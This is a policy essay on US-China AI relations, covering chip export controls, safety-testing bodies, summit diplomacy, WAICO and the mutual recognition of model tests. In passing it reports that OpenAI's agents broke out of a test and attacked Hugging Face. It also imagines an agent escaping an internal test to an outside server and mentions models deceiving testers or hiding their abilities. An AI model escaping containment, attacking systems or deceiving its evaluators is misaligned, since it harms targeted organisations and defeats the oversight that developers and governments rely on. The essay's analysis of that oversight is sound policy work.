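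Safety tests probably need little computing power compared with training. The laboratories claim that a developer short of chips will cut corners on safety, but this is hard to believe if they mean that the tests need too much computing power. Suppose a developer gives an agent 10,000 tasks, and each uses a million tokens. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 100 billion operations per token, so the tests would take about 10^21 operations. The largest Chinese training runs used about 20,000 times as many. Even a hundred rounds of such tests would add only about half a percent to the computing power used for training.

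The argument is stronger when applied to people's time. An engineer who spends three months making a model run on Huawei's chips cannot spend those months looking for ways the model deceives its testers. Some safety research also needs more computing power than testing does, such as retraining a model many times to see whether its safeguards survive.

Most Chinese developers have published neither safety policies nor risk evaluations, though neither requires better chips. Z.ai trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips and still had security partners review GLM-5.3 before releasing it. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test even though the company had far better access to chips. The chip shortage probably prevents some safety research in China, but there is little reason to expect that developers with more chips would use them for tests that no rule requires.

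### The US security case

US officials justify the controls mainly by arguing that powerful models could help China's armed forces, spies and hackers. The Commerce Department says advanced AI could help develop sophisticated weapons and conduct cyber-espionage, according to Barik in *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

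Some evidence supports Bessent's concern, such as CrowdStrike's account of the attacks in which hackers used DeepSeek's model. Chip controls are a poor answer to this problem, though, because they can slow the training of the next Chinese model but not the use of copies that hackers already have. Singh reports that US policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, but an American ban would not stop hackers outside the US.

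Such a ban could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for help when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, because an American model had refused its requests, according to Graylin and colleagues. The stronger argument for the controls is that if Chinese models stay seven months behind, American companies have seven months to fix the flaws their own models find before a Chinese model with the same skill is free to download.

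### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments have discussed AI risks on and off since 2024, while the chip controls changed around them.

| Date and place | What happened on AI | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | First official dialogue on AI | No second round |
| November 2024, Lima | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
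| May 2026, Beijing | China announced a new AI dialogue as a result of the summit | The US issued no matching statement at first |
| September 2026, Washington | Agreement on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | When the channel would start to operate |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | Definitions, dates and a text |

The Geneva talks ended with the change of US president. The Asia Society blames this partly on who took part. The White House's national security staff and the State Department led the American side, and China's foreign ministry sent its North America department. Neither side gave a leading role to an office that could test a frontier model or hold back its release.

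At the September summit, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name is misleading because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. The Trump administration uses it for all AI, so an agreement on "super intelligence" may concern an ordinary chatbot or a drone.

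Bessent described the plans for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

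Six days later the US government announced its rule on rented chips. The Vanguard USA quotes the export control bureau as saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Bessent's Treasury was therefore preparing to discuss safety tests with China while tightening limits on China's access to computing power. He can defend this, since rivals often negotiate about accidents while they compete, but it gives Chinese officials reason to ask whether the safety talks serve the same purpose as the chip rules.

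Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the summit itself he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. He may think he can reject rules from an international body and still agree on a few with Xi, but that position leaves little room for outside inspectors.

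The most specific result concerned military operations. Bessent said both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a person who approves an operation may have no say over the targets an AI system later picks, and nobody has defined "major".

China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement also mentioned human control, and the White House had not yet published its own statement when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reported on the meeting. Bessent is therefore the main source for the military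 promise.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session by its November deadline. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which could mean only that it would be on the agenda. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

### Who can test, who can decide and who negotiates

In both China and the United States, the people who can test a model mostly work in different offices from those who can act on a bad result, which would make an agreement on testing hard to carry out.

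| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory; CAICT |
| Judge threats to the state | National Security Agency and other security agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
| Hold back a model | No settled owner; the Commerce Department can use export rules | CAC for public services; commerce ministry for exports, under the October draft |
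| Negotiate | Treasury, with the State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other US government body, but its agreements with developers are voluntary and its political position is weak. In April, the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. An executive order from the same month invites, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, mainly for classified tests of hacking skills.

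Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment to see whether they could help with nuclear weapons. In this narrow field, they have gone further than CAISI. The Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese testers have comparable ties to the security ministries that would let them examine models under classified conditions.

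Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has more influence over the CAC and the security ministries than the diplomats who attend the talks do. He sits on the Party commissions for national security and cyberspace, so a warning from the CAC can reach Xi quickly through him. US negotiators may never meet Cai, and may learn more from who does attend. The Asia Society is watching for Zeng Yi, who led the World Internet Conference's two reports on frontier risk, because his presence would suggest that China wants a technical discussion.

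Trump's habit of negotiating personally with Xi partly gets around this problem, since both can overrule their ministries. The two leaders could quickly agree that dangerous models need tests, but experts would still have to define "dangerous" and choose the tests.

### China's answer to foreign safety institutes

The China AI Safety & Development Association (CnAISDA) is usually the first body American or British officials hear about when they want a technical counterpart in China. Its backers at the Paris launch in February 2025 included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The network includes CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Tsinghua institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

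The association does not test models itself, although several of its members do. It has no evident authority to make a developer hand over a model, and its leaders cannot negotiate for the government. One member, the Beijing Academy, is awkward for American officials because it has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025.

In the Asia Society's reports from Shanghai, Paul Triolo describes a division of labour in which Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models, while groups in Beijing work out which risks matter and why. The laboratory's OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of tests on open and closed models. Triolo thinks foreigners have looked for the wrong thing. A country can have good testers without one famous institute, and this network has a wider range of skills than a new agency could hire in a year.

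Problems arise when the members disagree or a developer refuses to cooperate. Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, so Alibaba or DeepSeek might hesitate to show it an unreleased one. Triolo finds little public evidence that it could compel them or that its findings affect an official approval. If CnAISDA found a severe danger in a closed model, it could pass on the warning but not stop the release. The government could fix this fairly easily by naming one member as the official tester and giving it a right of access, which would also give CAISI a counterpart to contact.

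### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has been building international bodies for AI while holding talks with the United States. It published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and Xi promoted a new organisation at the APEC summit that November. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai.

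Graylin and colleagues list Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba among WAICO's reported founders. No major Western democracy joined. WAICO is an independent body of governments that invokes the principles of the UN Charter. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Its work appears to centre on training, computing power and data for developing countries. At the conference the next day, Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres with South-East Asian and African countries.

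WAICO's reported programme includes no inspections of frontier models, no shared danger thresholds and no duty on members to report incidents. It could still affect safety indirectly. If WAICO trains a few hundred officials from Laos or Pakistan to evaluate models with Chinese methods, those countries may later adopt Chinese standards, including those on political content.

Alvin Wang Graylin thinks China did intend to compete with the UN, which had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva ten days earlier. But he finds that the two programmes overlap enough in substance that they could work together, and he recommends that Western countries join WAICO as observers. This is a good recommendation because observing requires little and would show early whether WAICO takes up testing standards. Governments also have their own reasons to be interested in WAICO, since it offers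 the skills and infrastructure that they put first, whereas most non-governmental groups that wrote to the UN before the Geneva meeting put safety first.

The United States has leverage over some of these countries through chips. Indonesia and Brazil, both reported founders of WAICO, now need US licences for advanced chips, as do Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Commerce Department cites the risk that chips will be diverted to China. Singapore and Malaysia are not among the founders that Graylin and colleagues name, so WAICO membership doesn't explain well which countries need licences. But the department also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. If Indonesia or Brazil wants both Chinese training and American chips, it will have to consider how each side reacts.

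### Accepting each other's test results

If China and the United States recognised each other's tests, developers would not have to repeat the same tests, and each government would know more about the other country's models. Zhou Bowen asked TC260's AI safety group to look for ways to achieve this mutual recognition. At the Shanghai conference, several Chinese participants also raised the idea of an international testing standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

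For example, a Chinese company might be about to release a closed model that, according to Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives no useful help with growing a pathogen. Before CAISI could rely on this finding, it would need to know which version the laboratory had tested, whether the safety filters were on, how hard the testers had tried to bypass them, and what the model had answered. Sharing the answers would be risky because they might contain hazardous biology and would show an adversary how to break the model's safeguards.

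The same would apply in the other direction, with the added problem of secrecy. The June executive order classifies the US benchmark for hacking skills because the benchmark could reveal what American agencies can do. US officials can hardly ask China to accept a result from a test it is not allowed to see.

Each side also has reason to doubt the other's testers. Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed and builds models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. The January rule on the H200 suggests that Washington is far from accepting a Chinese result. US officials accept confirmation of a chip's speed only from a laboratory that has its headquarters in the United States, does the work there and is free of Chinese control, and speed is much easier to measure than whether an AI model hides its abilities.

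Some narrower exchanges would need far less trust:

| Exchange | What each side reveals | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A common list of incident types | Its definitions | Agreeing on the words |
| The same public test on the same open-weight model | Its scores and methods | Few leading US models are open |
| Alerts about serious incidents | That something has gone wrong, and how to contain it | Admitting it in time |
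| Methods for testing biological risk | How its testers work, without the hazardous questions | Keeping the details from leaking |
| Acceptance of results on closed models | Model access, full methods and raw answers | Nearly everything above |

Testing the same open model would be a good place to start. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could each download GLM-5.3 and test it on 500 questions from a common bank. If the true success rate were 80%, chance alone would rarely make their results differ by more than about five points. A gap of 15 points would mean that they had used the model differently, and they could look for the reason without disclosing confidential information. After a dozen such comparisons, each would have some idea of how far to trust the other's tests of models it could not download itself.

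This exchange favours Washington because most leading open models are Chinese, so both governments would mainly learn about Chinese models. American developers could balance it by contributing an older closed model that they no longer sell. They may refuse, but an old model's weaknesses are less useful to a competitor than a new one's.

Biology is a better subject than hacking for the first exchange of methods, because neither government gains if a terrorist can make a pathogen, whereas the two governments hack each other. Graylin found his Chinese contacts more open to proposals about people misusing AI than to proposals about AI escaping human control. He includes cyber misuse among the promising subjects, but the Asia Society points out that Chinese operations against US infrastructure make it especially sensitive. Criminal ransomware might be a narrow enough subject for both governments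 to discuss.

As a precedent for handling incidents, Graylin cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two navies did not trust each other, but they agreed on how ships should signal and keep their distance because neither wanted a collision to start a war. An AI channel could use the same approach, with a fixed form stating which kind of system is out of control, what it is attacking and whom to call.

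However, governments can use the channel to share only what they know. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from an internal test to a server in Ohio, China's foreign ministry might first learn of it from the Americans, because China's reporting rules hardly cover internal tests. Washington has a similar weakness, since it also relies heavily on companies to notice and report what their agents do. Each government could address its own weakness, without the other's permission, by requiring frontier developers to report any escape within hours.
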